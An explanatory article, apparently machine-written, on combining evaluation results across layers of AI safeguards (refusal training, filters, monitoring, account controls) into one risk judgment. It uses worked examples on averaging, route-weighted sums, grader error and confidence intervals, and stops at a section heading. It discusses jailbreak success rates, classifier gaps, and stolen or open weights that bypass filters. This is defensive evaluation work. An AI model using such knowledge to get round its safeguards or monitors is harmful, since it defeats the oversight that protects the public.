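# How to combine evaluation results across layers of AI safeguards into one risk judgment

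## The three test results and the decision they serve

AI developers test their strongest models for dangerous capabilities before release. They check, for instance, whether a model could help someone produce a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each do this under a frontier safety framework, a published policy for judging and limiting severe risks from these models.

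These tests rarely give one number, because developers test several versions of the same system. One has no safeguards, another has only the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the version customers use adds filters, monitoring and account controls. The customer version may not answer a request that the model without safeguards answers in full. The developer has to combine these results into one judgment about whether the product is safe enough to release.

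### What the safeguards do

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of safeguards for a hypothetical developer, and the large AI companies now run similar ones.

In refusal training, the developer teaches the model itself to follow written principles that forbid help with large-scale harm, so it declines such requests on its own. Some users try to bypass this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get help the model would otherwise refuse. In response, developers add known jailbreaks to the training.

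Filters are separate programs, mostly AI classifiers, that sit around the model. An input filter checks every request and rejects harmful ones before the model sees them. An output filter reads the request and the answer together and can block the answer before it reaches the user. Real systems filter in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations on sensitive biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model that reads those and blocks high-risk answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar pair for cybersecurity, in which a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and a second AI model helps decide what to block. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus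 4.8, so the user still gets an answer, but from a model with weaker hacking skills.

Monitoring and account controls act on people rather than single requests. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. Staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities, and identity checks make it hard for banned users to come back under a new name. OpenAI also has milder steps, such as moving an account to a stricter blocking setting.

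A ban cannot stop a user's first request but does much to prevent later ones, so a test that only counts answered requests will capture little of its effect. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose testing bans separately. Their red team, a group paid to break the safeguards, keeps its accounts during the main test, but its members learn when they would have been banned and take a time penalty. The size of that penalty is based on another test, in which a separate team tries to get past the identity checks.

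Refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls make up the safeguard stack. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes combining model-level and system-level measures as defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one failure does not cause harm.

A more basic kind of protection keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model altogether, by filtering the training data or making the model unlearn it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes such measures in its list of common ones, though Shah and colleagues considered unlearning technically elusive in 2025. These measures alter the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so they stay in place in every version tested, including the one with "no safeguards".

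### Three versions of one system

The unguarded variant is the model with its refusal training removed or never applied, and with no filters around it. Developers usually call it "helpful-only". Testing it measures what the model could do. The model-guarded variant has the refusal training but no outside filters, monitoring or bans, and testing it measures what the model will do when asked. The system-guarded variant is the product as deployed, with all its safeguards in place, and testing it measures what a user can get from it.

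SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers all three for one model, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026. SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risk, first tested the unguarded variant on a task about evading the safety screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. The variant scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. With its refusals intact and OpenAI's filters switched off, the model refused the same task outright. After the limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguarded product on a different, broader set of biology prompts. The product refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones. These results are compatible because the first measures whether the model can do the task, the second whether it refuses that task, and the third how the product responds to other prompts.

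The main reason to test an unguarded variant that no customer will use is that refusals can hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on know-how behind biological threats. The model scored 63.33% as marked and 90.00% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI uses the expert baseline of 80% as a warning line, so the same answers fell below or above it depending on how refusals were counted. The 90% is an upper bound, since the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong.

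Anthropic avoids some of this guesswork by running such tests on a helpful-only snapshot, a copy of the model saved earlier in training. That copy still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, so it was not completely unguarded.

A reassuring result can also have different causes. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version was far from able to run one autonomously, and the fully trained version refused. Even if the refusals had failed, the model's inability would have protected the public. Anthropic could no longer confidently say this of Mythos 5.1, a later model. Its helpful-only version scored in the range that the company associates with a higher tier of risk, though the company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated targets.

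Results for the model-guarded variant are the easiest to misread, because they look like results for the product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real gain in the model's own resistance, but it doesn't show how often a customer would succeed in jailbreaking the full product. OpenAI notes that its jailbreak tests on the bare model measure only one layer of the stack.

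The variants are less distinct than their names suggest. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages with its production filters off. Through the bare programming interface, 94.67% of the responses were harmless. On the claude.ai website, which places standing safety instructions ahead of each conversation, 99.53% were harmless, cutting the failure rate about elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%. Those instructions are part of the product, so a test that includes them already tests part of the system-guarded variant.

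A model can also be offered as more than one product. Under standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a security flaw. OpenAI measured 92% for users with Daybreak Blue, a program for verified defenders. A system-guarded result therefore needs to state whose access it describes. The labels also need checking. Anthropic in one place describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards", but it has the same weights as Fable 5.1 and refuses many harmful requests, so with the filters off it is a model-guarded variant.

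### The decision

Shah and colleagues use capability evaluations to test whether safeguards are necessary and red teaming to test whether they are sufficient. The unguarded result is mainly evidence about necessity. If the unguarded model cannot do the dangerous thing, the developer can stop there. If it can, the release decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which a high unguarded score cannot establish by itself.

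The decision depends on residual risk, the expected harm that remains once the safeguards are in place. Clymer and colleagues write it as a claim that a developer must defend, that given the safeguards, the expected large-scale harm from the AI assistant does not exceed a threshold T. They tie the claim to a threat actor, the kind of person or group whose misuse is being judged, with stated skill, money and time. Their threat actor is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. OpenAI considers a novice pursuing a known pathogen at one level of capability and an expert pursuing a new one at the next. The choice of actor can change the verdict even if the test results stay the same, because a filter that stops a novice may only delay an expert.

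The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* turns the same idea into a five-step process. The developer begins by stating what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the threat actors, and ends by combining all the evidence into a justification that they do prevent it. The Institute's summary gives no formula for combining the evidence. Developers also tend to give their verdicts in words rather than numbers. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the standard its framework sets for release. Shah and colleagues say that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research. Part of the problem is turning a failure rate into an amount of harm, which takes a separate model of what attackers would do with the answers. But first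 the developer has to decide which failure rate to use.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A developer writes 200 harmful requests and sends them, in the same wording, to every version of its system. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get a usable harmful answer.

| Version tested | Safeguards present | Requests fulfilled, of 200 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
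| Unguarded variant | None | 180 | 0.90 |
| Model-guarded variant | Refusal training | 36 | 0.18 |
| System-guarded variant | Refusal training, filters, monitoring, account controls | 9 | 0.045 |
| Unguarded model behind the filters alone | Filters | 27 | 0.135 |

The developer also tests the filters alone, a version no customer would see, to measure what they catch. Without this run, the developer would know only that the rate falls from 0.18 to 0.045 when the rest of the stack is added around the trained model.

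Evaluators can easily credit the wrong layer. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, examined two setups in which an added control appeared to separate harmful requests from benign ones. Its breakdown of the effect attributed +55.3 points to the model provider's own blocking, and −4.3 and 0.0 to the two added controls. The study recommends evaluating the whole path by which a user reaches the model, rather than the named control.

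In the invented example, the system-guarded run covers the whole path. It is a simple end-to-end test, which tests the assembled stack instead of each part separately. Nine of the 200 requests get through, and each is a joint failure, meaning every safeguard misses the same attempt. The test is simple because the 200 requests never change. An adaptive attacker, who changes method in response to the safeguards, might succeed more often than 9 times in 200.

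Three obvious rules can reduce these results to one number. Averaging takes the mean of the three variants' rates. Taking the worst case keeps only the highest rate. Composing probabilities multiplies each safeguard's chance of missing an attempt to estimate how often they all miss it. In its simplest form, composing assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one safeguard's miss does not change the chance that another misses.

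The rate measured on the deployed product is 0.045. The aim of composing is to reproduce that rate from tests of the parts. The plain average of the three results is (0.90 + 0.18 + 0.045) / 3 = 0.375, which is more than eight times the deployed rate. The maximum is 0.90, which is twenty times the deployed rate.

Suppose the developer has worked out the highest attack success rate it can tolerate. If that limit is between 0.045 and 0.375, the product passes on the deployed rate but fails on the average. If it is between 0.375 and 0.90, the product passes on the average but fails on the maximum.

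## Making the results comparable before combining them

All three rules use attack success rates in calculations, and the results are meaningful only if the rates measure the same thing. They do in the worked example, because every version received the same 200 requests. Published results are seldom this comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates involve rates that measure different things.

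Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem with a medical trial. If more patients are alive after two years on a new drug than after three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. An attack success rate likewise estimates the chance that a certain kind of attack on a certain kind of request gets a harmful answer. Two such rates can be compared only if the underlying chances are worth comparing and each reported rate measures its own chance accurately. A larger sample does not fix a failure to meet either condition. The conditions matter less to a red team that only wants to show a flaw exists, since one successful attack is enough.

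Test results for a layered system are comparable when every test uses the same requests, attack effort, grader, definition of success and model version.

### Requests and attack effort

If the filters are tested on easier requests than the bare model was, they will look more effective than they are. The requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a published set of 160 prompts, each meant to break an AI company's usage policy. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten on political activity, the team judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A high success rate for plain requests against a model trained to refuse is a warning sign that the requests may not be harmful. Harmless requests make every safeguard look less effective than it is,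 because a filter is marked down for correctly letting them through.

Each layer must also receive the request in the same form. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that decide whether an AI agent's next action, such as deleting a database, may go ahead. The test cases came with human-written descriptions, which Yang hid from the AI judges because they often gave away the answer. On one set of cases, showing a judge the descriptions eliminated all its misses.

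Differences in attack effort are harder to spot, because papers often don't report how many tries they used to get a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study generated 392 responses per request with its own method and kept the one that scored as most harmful, but generated only one with the rival. More tries raise the success rate even if the attack is no better. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that a ranking reversed when both methods had at most five responses per request. The method that had led by 32 percentage points then trailed by 50. The researchers also cut that method's separate searches from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole change.

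Unequal effort can even make a safeguard appear to help the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around two open models and attacked them. On Llama 2, the model that refuses more readily, attacks succeeded for 15% of requests on the bare model and 50% through one of the safeguards. But the search against the safeguard had continued from the prompts found in the search against the bare model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the final prompts from the second search on both, 42% succeeded on the bare model and 53% through the safeguard. Better prompts therefore explain most of the gap, which Alotaibi and Ahmed could see only by running identical prompts on both.

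Evaluators can report effort in money. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker spends before finding a jailbreak that works on a set share of requests in a given domain. It rates safeguards as weak below $500 and strong above $5,000. This puts different methods on one scale, but it assumes the attacker tries a fixed pool of candidate jailbreaks one at a time.

### The grader

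When there are thousands of answers, another AI model or a simple program usually judges whether each one is harmful. The choice of grader can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate for one class of attack with a program that only checks for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with an AI grader that judges whether the answer is specific and convincing. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed restated the request instead of answering it.

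Using one grader throughout helps, but it isn't enough, because a grader can make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues write the reported rate as

reported rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

In the paper's example, two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5 and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if the grader catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Layered systems seem especially prone to this error because an unguarded model answers directly, while a guarded one may hedge or answer only in part.

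Wrong flags distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of failed attempts would produce about four false successes in 200 requests, nearly half of the nine successes recorded for the deployed product in the worked example. A developer with nine flagged answers should have a person read all of them.

A grader can also give different results for the same answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 6,474 pairs of identical calls to the same grader, at the setting meant to remove randomness. The score changed in 17.6% of pairs, and the label (breach or no breach) changed in 4.7%. At that rate, about nine labels in 200 would change, although labels probably change less often for clear refusals than for borderline answers. To limit the effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed graded every distinct answer five times and took the majority.

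The same grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader judged 167 of those to be breaches. Counting the grader's refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

It is unclear whether automated graders more often overcount or undercount successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four AI graders against 6,642 human labels and found them barely better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false flags. But people labeled only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and any successful attacks that the first grader missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that an automated grader undercounted. On 618 answers, most of them chosen because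 they were hard to grade, one of the two researchers counted 494 breaches and the grader counted 402. Because the evidence is mixed, a developer cannot rely on a general correction factor and needs human labels on a sample of answers from each variant, including answers that the grader marked harmless.

### What counts as a success

Yang's study shows how much the number of misses can depend on how a miss is defined. It covers 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block, judged by a set of fixed rules and four AI judges. Besides allowing or blocking an action, a judge could send it to human review. Under Yang's lenient definition, a miss is an action that went ahead, so review counts as a catch. The strict definition counts review as a miss too, because the safeguard did not itself stop the action.

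One judge asked for review 47 times. Its miss rate was 1.4% on the lenient count and 9.8% on the strict one, which turned the most accurate judge into an ordinary one. Yang lists four more conclusions that changed:

- Adding this judge to the other three caught 21 more harmful actions on the lenient count and 13 on the strict one.
- The apparent benefit of using a judge from a different vendor roughly halved.
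- Stacks of rules plus a judge significantly beat stacks of two judges in 6 of 12 comparisons on the lenient count, and in all 12 on the strict one.
- The judge's misses had seemed less tied to those of the other judges, and this difference disappeared.

Each time, the lenient count favored the judge that deferred most. The right count depends on whether a human reviewer is available to take the deferred case. Yang had no data on that, so the paper reports both counts.

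Chat products raise the same problem. Fable 5.1 sends flagged requests to an older model, and an evaluator has to decide whether a weaker answer from that model counts as a success for the attacker. In the worked example, a request held for review counts as a success only if someone releases the answer.

The number of prompts a safeguard blocks doesn't measure how many harmful answers it prevents. On Llama 2, one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

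Each evaluation should also state what it counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the example of the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

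### The model version

A model version other than the one requested may answer without any visible sign. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the four judges and sent the cases in 112 batches, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of those batches. In 36 of the 50, the only trace was the field in each call's record naming the model that answered.

The switches were also uneven, with the older model judging 79% of the should-block cases in a set about cloud systems and infrastructure but 32% of those in the benchmark used to tune the rules. Comparing this judge's results on the two sets would therefore partly mean comparing two models. Yang had planned to keep only the batches from whichever version answered most of them. That would have left 279 of the 560 cases, so the paper uses every batch and also reports the two versions separately. It does not explain the switches.

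The model version can change the result a lot. On the lenient count, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. An earlier run, also recorded as Sonnet 4.6, missed 38 and raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 76 in the later run. The two Sonnet 4.6 runs used different instructions and delivered the cases differently, so a developer should log those settings along with the version.

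Anthropic's unguarded variant, a helpful-only snapshot, comes from earlier in training than the released model, so the difference between their results reflects both the safeguards and anything else that changed in between.

### Three meanings of "failing together"

A developer who passes all five checks can still measure the wrong thing. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

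- **Behavior-level co-vulnerability:** whether the same harmful requests are reachable past each safeguard when the attacker works on each one separately and can write a new prompt for each.
- **Prompt-level co-failure:** whether two safeguards miss the same prompt.
- **Assembled-stack residual:** how often an attacker succeeds against the whole deployed stack.

Multiplying miss rates is a way to estimate the second quantity, but researchers often measure the first because the obvious experiment is to attack each safeguard in turn and compare the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that an earlier version of their work took this approach and described the safeguards as failing on the same inputs, when the inputs were different.

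None of the three sets an upper or lower limit on another, as these invented cases show.

| Invented case | Same requests reachable past each safeguard | Both miss the same prompt | Attacker beats the assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each safeguard has its own weak spot, and no prompt fits both | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| The tested prompts each beat only one safeguard, but an attacker facing both finds new prompts that beat both | Often | Rarely | Often |
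| Both miss the same prompts side by side, but in the product the first rewrites the prompt and the second catches the new version | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Separate attacks mostly fail, but a shared set of stronger prompts gets past both | Rarely | Often | Often |

The last case can happen because a measured rate depends on how well the attacker searched, even though any prompt that beats both safeguards also beats each one. In the Llama 2 result, for example, the search against the bare model succeeded for 15% of requests, while prompts from a different search succeeded against the same model for 42%.

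The nine successes in the worked example are prompts that got past every layer of the assembled stack, so they reflect any effect that one layer has on the next. They may understate how much can get through the stack, because nobody searched for new prompts. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the assembled stack let through more than the separate results predicted wherever they had enough data to tell.

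### How much 200 requests can show

Nine successes in 200 trials give a measured rate of 0.045, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.02 to 0.08. If the true rate were below this range, fewer than 2.5% of such tests would produce nine or more successes. If it were above the range, fewer than 2.5% would produce nine or fewer. For a developer who can tolerate a rate of up to 0.06, the measured rate is acceptable, but the true rate could still be above the limit.

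The textbook formula, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.016 to 0.074, so the highest plausible rate looks lower than it does with the exact interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this formula on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With no successes, the interval has zero width, as if the rate were certainly zero. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, here 0.024 to 0.083, because the exact interval tends to be a little too wide. For a safety limit, though, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

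Suppose the product had let through none of the 200. If its true rate were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.015. The developer could therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 1.5%. A common shortcut for estimating this bound is to divide three by the number of trials. For 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, Kaur gives the corresponding bound as 0.57%.

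These bounds are weak for rare failures. A product with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would pass a 200-request test with no failures about 82% of the time. Kaur calculates that getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem: 2,000 sampled responses per model typically contain no failures, so nobody can tell whether further training made failures rarer. It proposes making failures more common by reversing the change that the training made to the model's output scores, counting them, and estimating the original rates from those counts. The method covers one prompt at a time, so it cannot show which other prompts would fail.

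All of these figures assume independent trials, but test requests often aren't independent, because people write them in families from shared templates. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is how strongly results within a family agree. If the 200 requests came in 20 families of ten with ρ = 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last answer, has run only one trial.

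Using the same requests throughout does have a statistical benefit, because the developer can compare results request by request. On the more easily attacked of their two models, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured 74% attack success without one of the safeguards and 65% with it, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped slightly. Matching the attempts gave clearer evidence of a difference, with 43 succeeding only without the safeguard and 15 only with it. If the safeguard had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 10,000.

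Finally, finding no failures means little if the test could not have detected one. Kaur therefore asks for a positive control, a run against a model known to be capable of the harm. In the worked example, the unguarded variant serves this purpose. It fulfilled 180 of the 200 requests, which shows that the requests can elicit harmful answers and that the grader can recognize them. But because that variant has no safeguards to get past, the run doesn't show whether the red team is skilled. To check that, the developer could have the same team attack a stack with a known weakness and see whether they find it.

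## Averaging the results

The plain average of the three results in the worked example is 0.375. It estimates the probability that a harmful request would succeed if an attacker were equally likely to get the unguarded variant, the model-guarded variant or the deployed product. No developer gives out its models this way. Most people who send a harmful request send it to the public product, and very few people outside the company ever get to try the unguarded variant.

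With equal weights, the average also changes little when the deployed rate changes a lot, because most of the total comes from the unguarded variant's 0.90, which no safeguard can change. If the developer improves its filters until the deployed rate falls tenfold, from 0.045 to 0.0045, the average falls only from 0.375 to 0.3615. If the outer safeguards stop working and the product becomes no safer than the bare trained model, the deployed rate quadruples to 0.18, but the average rises only to 0.42.

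The average also depends on how many variants the developer tests. The developer in the example ran the filters alone and measured 0.135, and including that run lowers the average to 0.315. Testing a second, nearly identical unguarded snapshot instead would raise it to 0.506. The risk is the same in every case because customers have the same product.

Benchmarks have this problem too, because near-copies of a task give extra weight to whatever the task measures. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes making similar tasks share their weight, so that adding a near-copy hardly affects the weights of tasks unlike it. The benchmark's designer has to supply the measure of similarity. If the two unguarded snapshots shared one weight, the average would return to 0.375. That fixes the double counting, but the result still describes an attacker who gets a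 variant at random.

### Weighting each route by its use

The average becomes meaningful if each weight is the share of harmful attempts that reach that variant:

P(success) = sum over all routes of P(route) × P(success given route).

This is the law of total probability. It is exact if every attempt takes one route and the developer knows the true success rate of the attempts on each route.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, mentions several such routes. Its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse include classifiers on the product, but some trusted users are exempt from them. Under the policy, developers should also consider theft of the model's weights and, for the most capable systems, internal tools with fewer restrictions than the product. A developer that publishes its weights creates another route.

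Suppose the harmful attempts in the worked example divide as follows. The shares are invented, like the rates.

| Route | Share of harmful attempts | Attack success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | 97.9% | 0.045 | 0.0441 |
| Trusted customers and staff using the model without filters | 2% | 0.18 | 0.0036 |
| Stolen weights with the refusal training removed | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.0009 |
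| All routes | 100% | | 0.0486 |

The total, 0.0486, is a little above the deployed rate. It also changes as it should when the safeguards change. If the outer safeguards on the public product stop working, it rises to 0.181. If they improve tenfold, it falls to 0.0089, and about half of the remaining successes come from the 2.1% of attempts that avoid the public product. At that point, more work on the filters would achieve less than tighter control of the other routes.

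The weighted sum doesn't assume that safeguards fail independently, because the 0.045 comes from a test of the assembled stack and already includes the joint failures among the 200 requests. But a route can remove several safeguards at once. Someone who runs stolen weights on their own computers avoids the filters, monitoring and account controls, and can then try to remove the refusal training. A defense-in-depth claim about the public product therefore has little bearing on this route, however many layers the product has.

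### If the weights leak

Suppose someone steals the weights and shares them online, and the share of harmful attempts made with the unguarded model grows from 0.1% to 10%, all of it taken from the public product. The weighted sum becomes

0.88 × 0.045 + 0.02 × 0.18 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.133,

which is almost three times the earlier figure, although the product is as safe as before. If half of all attempts use the stolen copy, the result is 0.475.

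A leak may also add new attempts instead of just moving existing ones. If the developer's system receives 10,000 harmful attempts a year, about 486 succeed. Another 1,000 attempts on a stolen copy, whose users nobody can ban, would add 900 successes. The average success rate would rise from about 0.049 to 0.126, and the number of successes would nearly triple. The success rate alone does not capture growth in the number of attempts.

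An attacker does not need to steal the weights of some developers' models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral as publishing the weights of their frontier models without tamper-resistant safeguards. These companies can put filters around their own hosted services, but an attacker can avoid those filters by downloading the model.

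The main weakness of the weighted sum is that it assumes attackers' routes are fixed in advance and that attackers don't move toward the weakest one. That may be reasonable for people who misuse whatever chatbot they already have. It is a poor assumption after a public leak, and it fails for a determined attacker who compares the routes and picks the easiest.

### Where the shares could come from

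For the routes it controls, a developer could use its own logs to count the harmful requests that arrive through the public product, trusted accounts and internal tools. The count has to include only harmful attempts, since a program for verified researchers might carry a lot of traffic and very little misuse. Monitoring doesn't catch every attempt, and it is most likely to miss the ones that also got past the filters, which biases the count. A developer can reduce this bias by having people review a random sample of unflagged conversations, although harmful attempts may be too rare for a sample to find many.

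Harmful attempts made with stolen weights leave no logs with the developer, so the developer has to estimate their share by judging who could steal the model and what they would do with it. This share also affects the result most. Suppose the developer can tolerate a rate of 0.06. If trusted customers and staff account for 10% of harmful attempts instead of 2%, the weighted sum is 0.0594, still just within the limit. For stolen weights, raising the share from 0.1% to about 1.4% is enough to exceed the limit, and I doubt anyone could tell those two shares apart.

 

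A leak also either happens or doesn't. If the developer puts the chance of a leak at 5%, and expects a rate of 0.133 after a leak and 0.0486 otherwise, the overall expected rate is 0.0528. That is within the limit of 0.06, but the rate after a leak is more than twice the limit. Reporting both rates and the estimated chance of a leak gives the decision-maker more information than the average alone.

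The shares also depend on the threat actor. Clymer and colleagues' novice with less than $30,000 is unlikely to steal a frontier model, but a state might. If the developer pools all threat actors, the many novices will outweigh the few capable attackers in the average, so each threat actor needs a separate calculation. The success rates may also need to differ, because a team able to steal the weights is probably better at using them than the testers who wrote the 200 requests.

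A route that carries few of the attempts can still supply many of the successes if its success rate is much higher. Astra's rates on exploit tasks were 2.4% under standard access and 92% for verified defenders. If those rates held for malicious users, and one malicious attempt in a hundred came through a verified account, that 1% of attempts would supply about 28% of the successes.

### Averages in published benchmarks

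Public safety rankings often use plain averages, usually across hazards or attack methods rather than access routes. The Risk Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, is the unweighted mean of six tests, each scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores safer. The Center runs the tests itself so that every model faces the same ones. This makes the scores comparable between models but doesn't justify weighting the six tests equally.

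The Future of Life Institute reproduces the scores as of May 2026. These are the three models with the best averages of the eight it lists:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance of AI agents to attack | 44.5 | 41.5 | 90.1 |
| Refusal of hazardous virology questions | 42.3 | 84.0 | 43.9 |
| Overconfidence on academic questions | 28.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 |
| Lying under pressure | 17.1 | 9.9 | 48.3 |
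| Deception in text-based games | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| Harmful actions in text adventures | 20.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 |
| Average | 34.8 | 42.3 | 47.1 |

GPT-5.5 has the second-best average despite scoring 84.0 on hazardous virology, about twice as high as either of the other two. Its good result on lying offsets much of this. With the worst possible virology score, 100, its average would be 45.0 and it would still rank second. Grok 4.3 ranks third despite scoring 90.1 on attacks against agents, partly because it has the lowest score of any listed model for harm in text adventures. A model's good behavior in a game does not reduce the risk that it will help someone make biological weapons.

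Missing results cause another problem. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 has no score for attacks on agents, so its average of 56.3 covers only five tests. If the missing score fell within the range of the other models' scores, Qwen could rank anywhere from fourth to seventh. The index also leaves out how people can access each model. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 has a slightly better average than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Z.ai, unlike Google, publishes the weights of its frontier models.

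Some averages give a weak result more weight than the plain mean does. HiveTrace, a leaderboard for programs that filter harmful requests, combines related test sets with a harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, and then combines the groups with a geometric mean. Its stated purpose is to keep easy tests from hiding a poor result. For scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10, where higher is better, the plain mean is 0.69 and the harmonic mean is 0.25. This weighting suits a filter that has to handle every kind of test, but not the three variants in the worked example, because the unguarded model's low score would dominate the verdict on a product that doesn't expose that model.

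Designers can also choose unequal weights, but these are usually judgments about importance. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, announced new weights for its RiskRubric scores that cut security from 25% to 20% and gave 16% to a new category for whether an AI service stays within its assigned scope. A service with 40 points for security and 90 for everything else would go from 77.5 to 80 without changing at all.

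The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium, averages across attacks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5, which starts with 1,200 prompts in twelve hazard categories and applies every attack tactic to every prompt, so that no tactic or prompt counts more than another. The score is the share of answers that do not violate the benchmark's safety standard. The benchmark sets grades mostly by comparing a system's rate of unsafe answers with a reference system's. A grade of "Good", for instance, means a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate.

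The benchmark also reports the gap between the scores with and without attacks, which is more informative here than their average. Across 39 text models, the share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack. The automated grader wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe answers in a check against known labels, so the absolute rates are rough.

The average drop was about 20 percentage points, although for all but one tactic, at least one model's score fell by more than 30. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that weak tactics dampen the effect of strong ones on the score. If one tactic succeeds 90% of the time and 19 others each succeed 1% of the time, the average is 5.5%. Adding 20 more weak tactics lowers it to 3.2%, but anyone who knows the strong tactic still succeeds 90% of the time. An average would also mislead for the results in Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), where the gap between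 attack success in single messages and in longer conversations ranged from −34.74 points for Amazon's Nova Lite to +55.25 for Gemini 3 Pro. For Gemini, the mean of the two rates would be about 28 points away from each.

Averaging can also hide how severe failures are. In the MLCommons score, an unsafe answer about defamation counts as much as one about weapons of mass destruction. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass/fail rates, which ignore how bad a failure is.

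Goel and colleagues say their grade is not a risk assessment, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. They recommend choosing tactics that represent how people actually attack systems in use. That would bring the score closer to the weighted sum over routes but, as with that sum, it is difficult to find out what attackers really do.

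## Multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails

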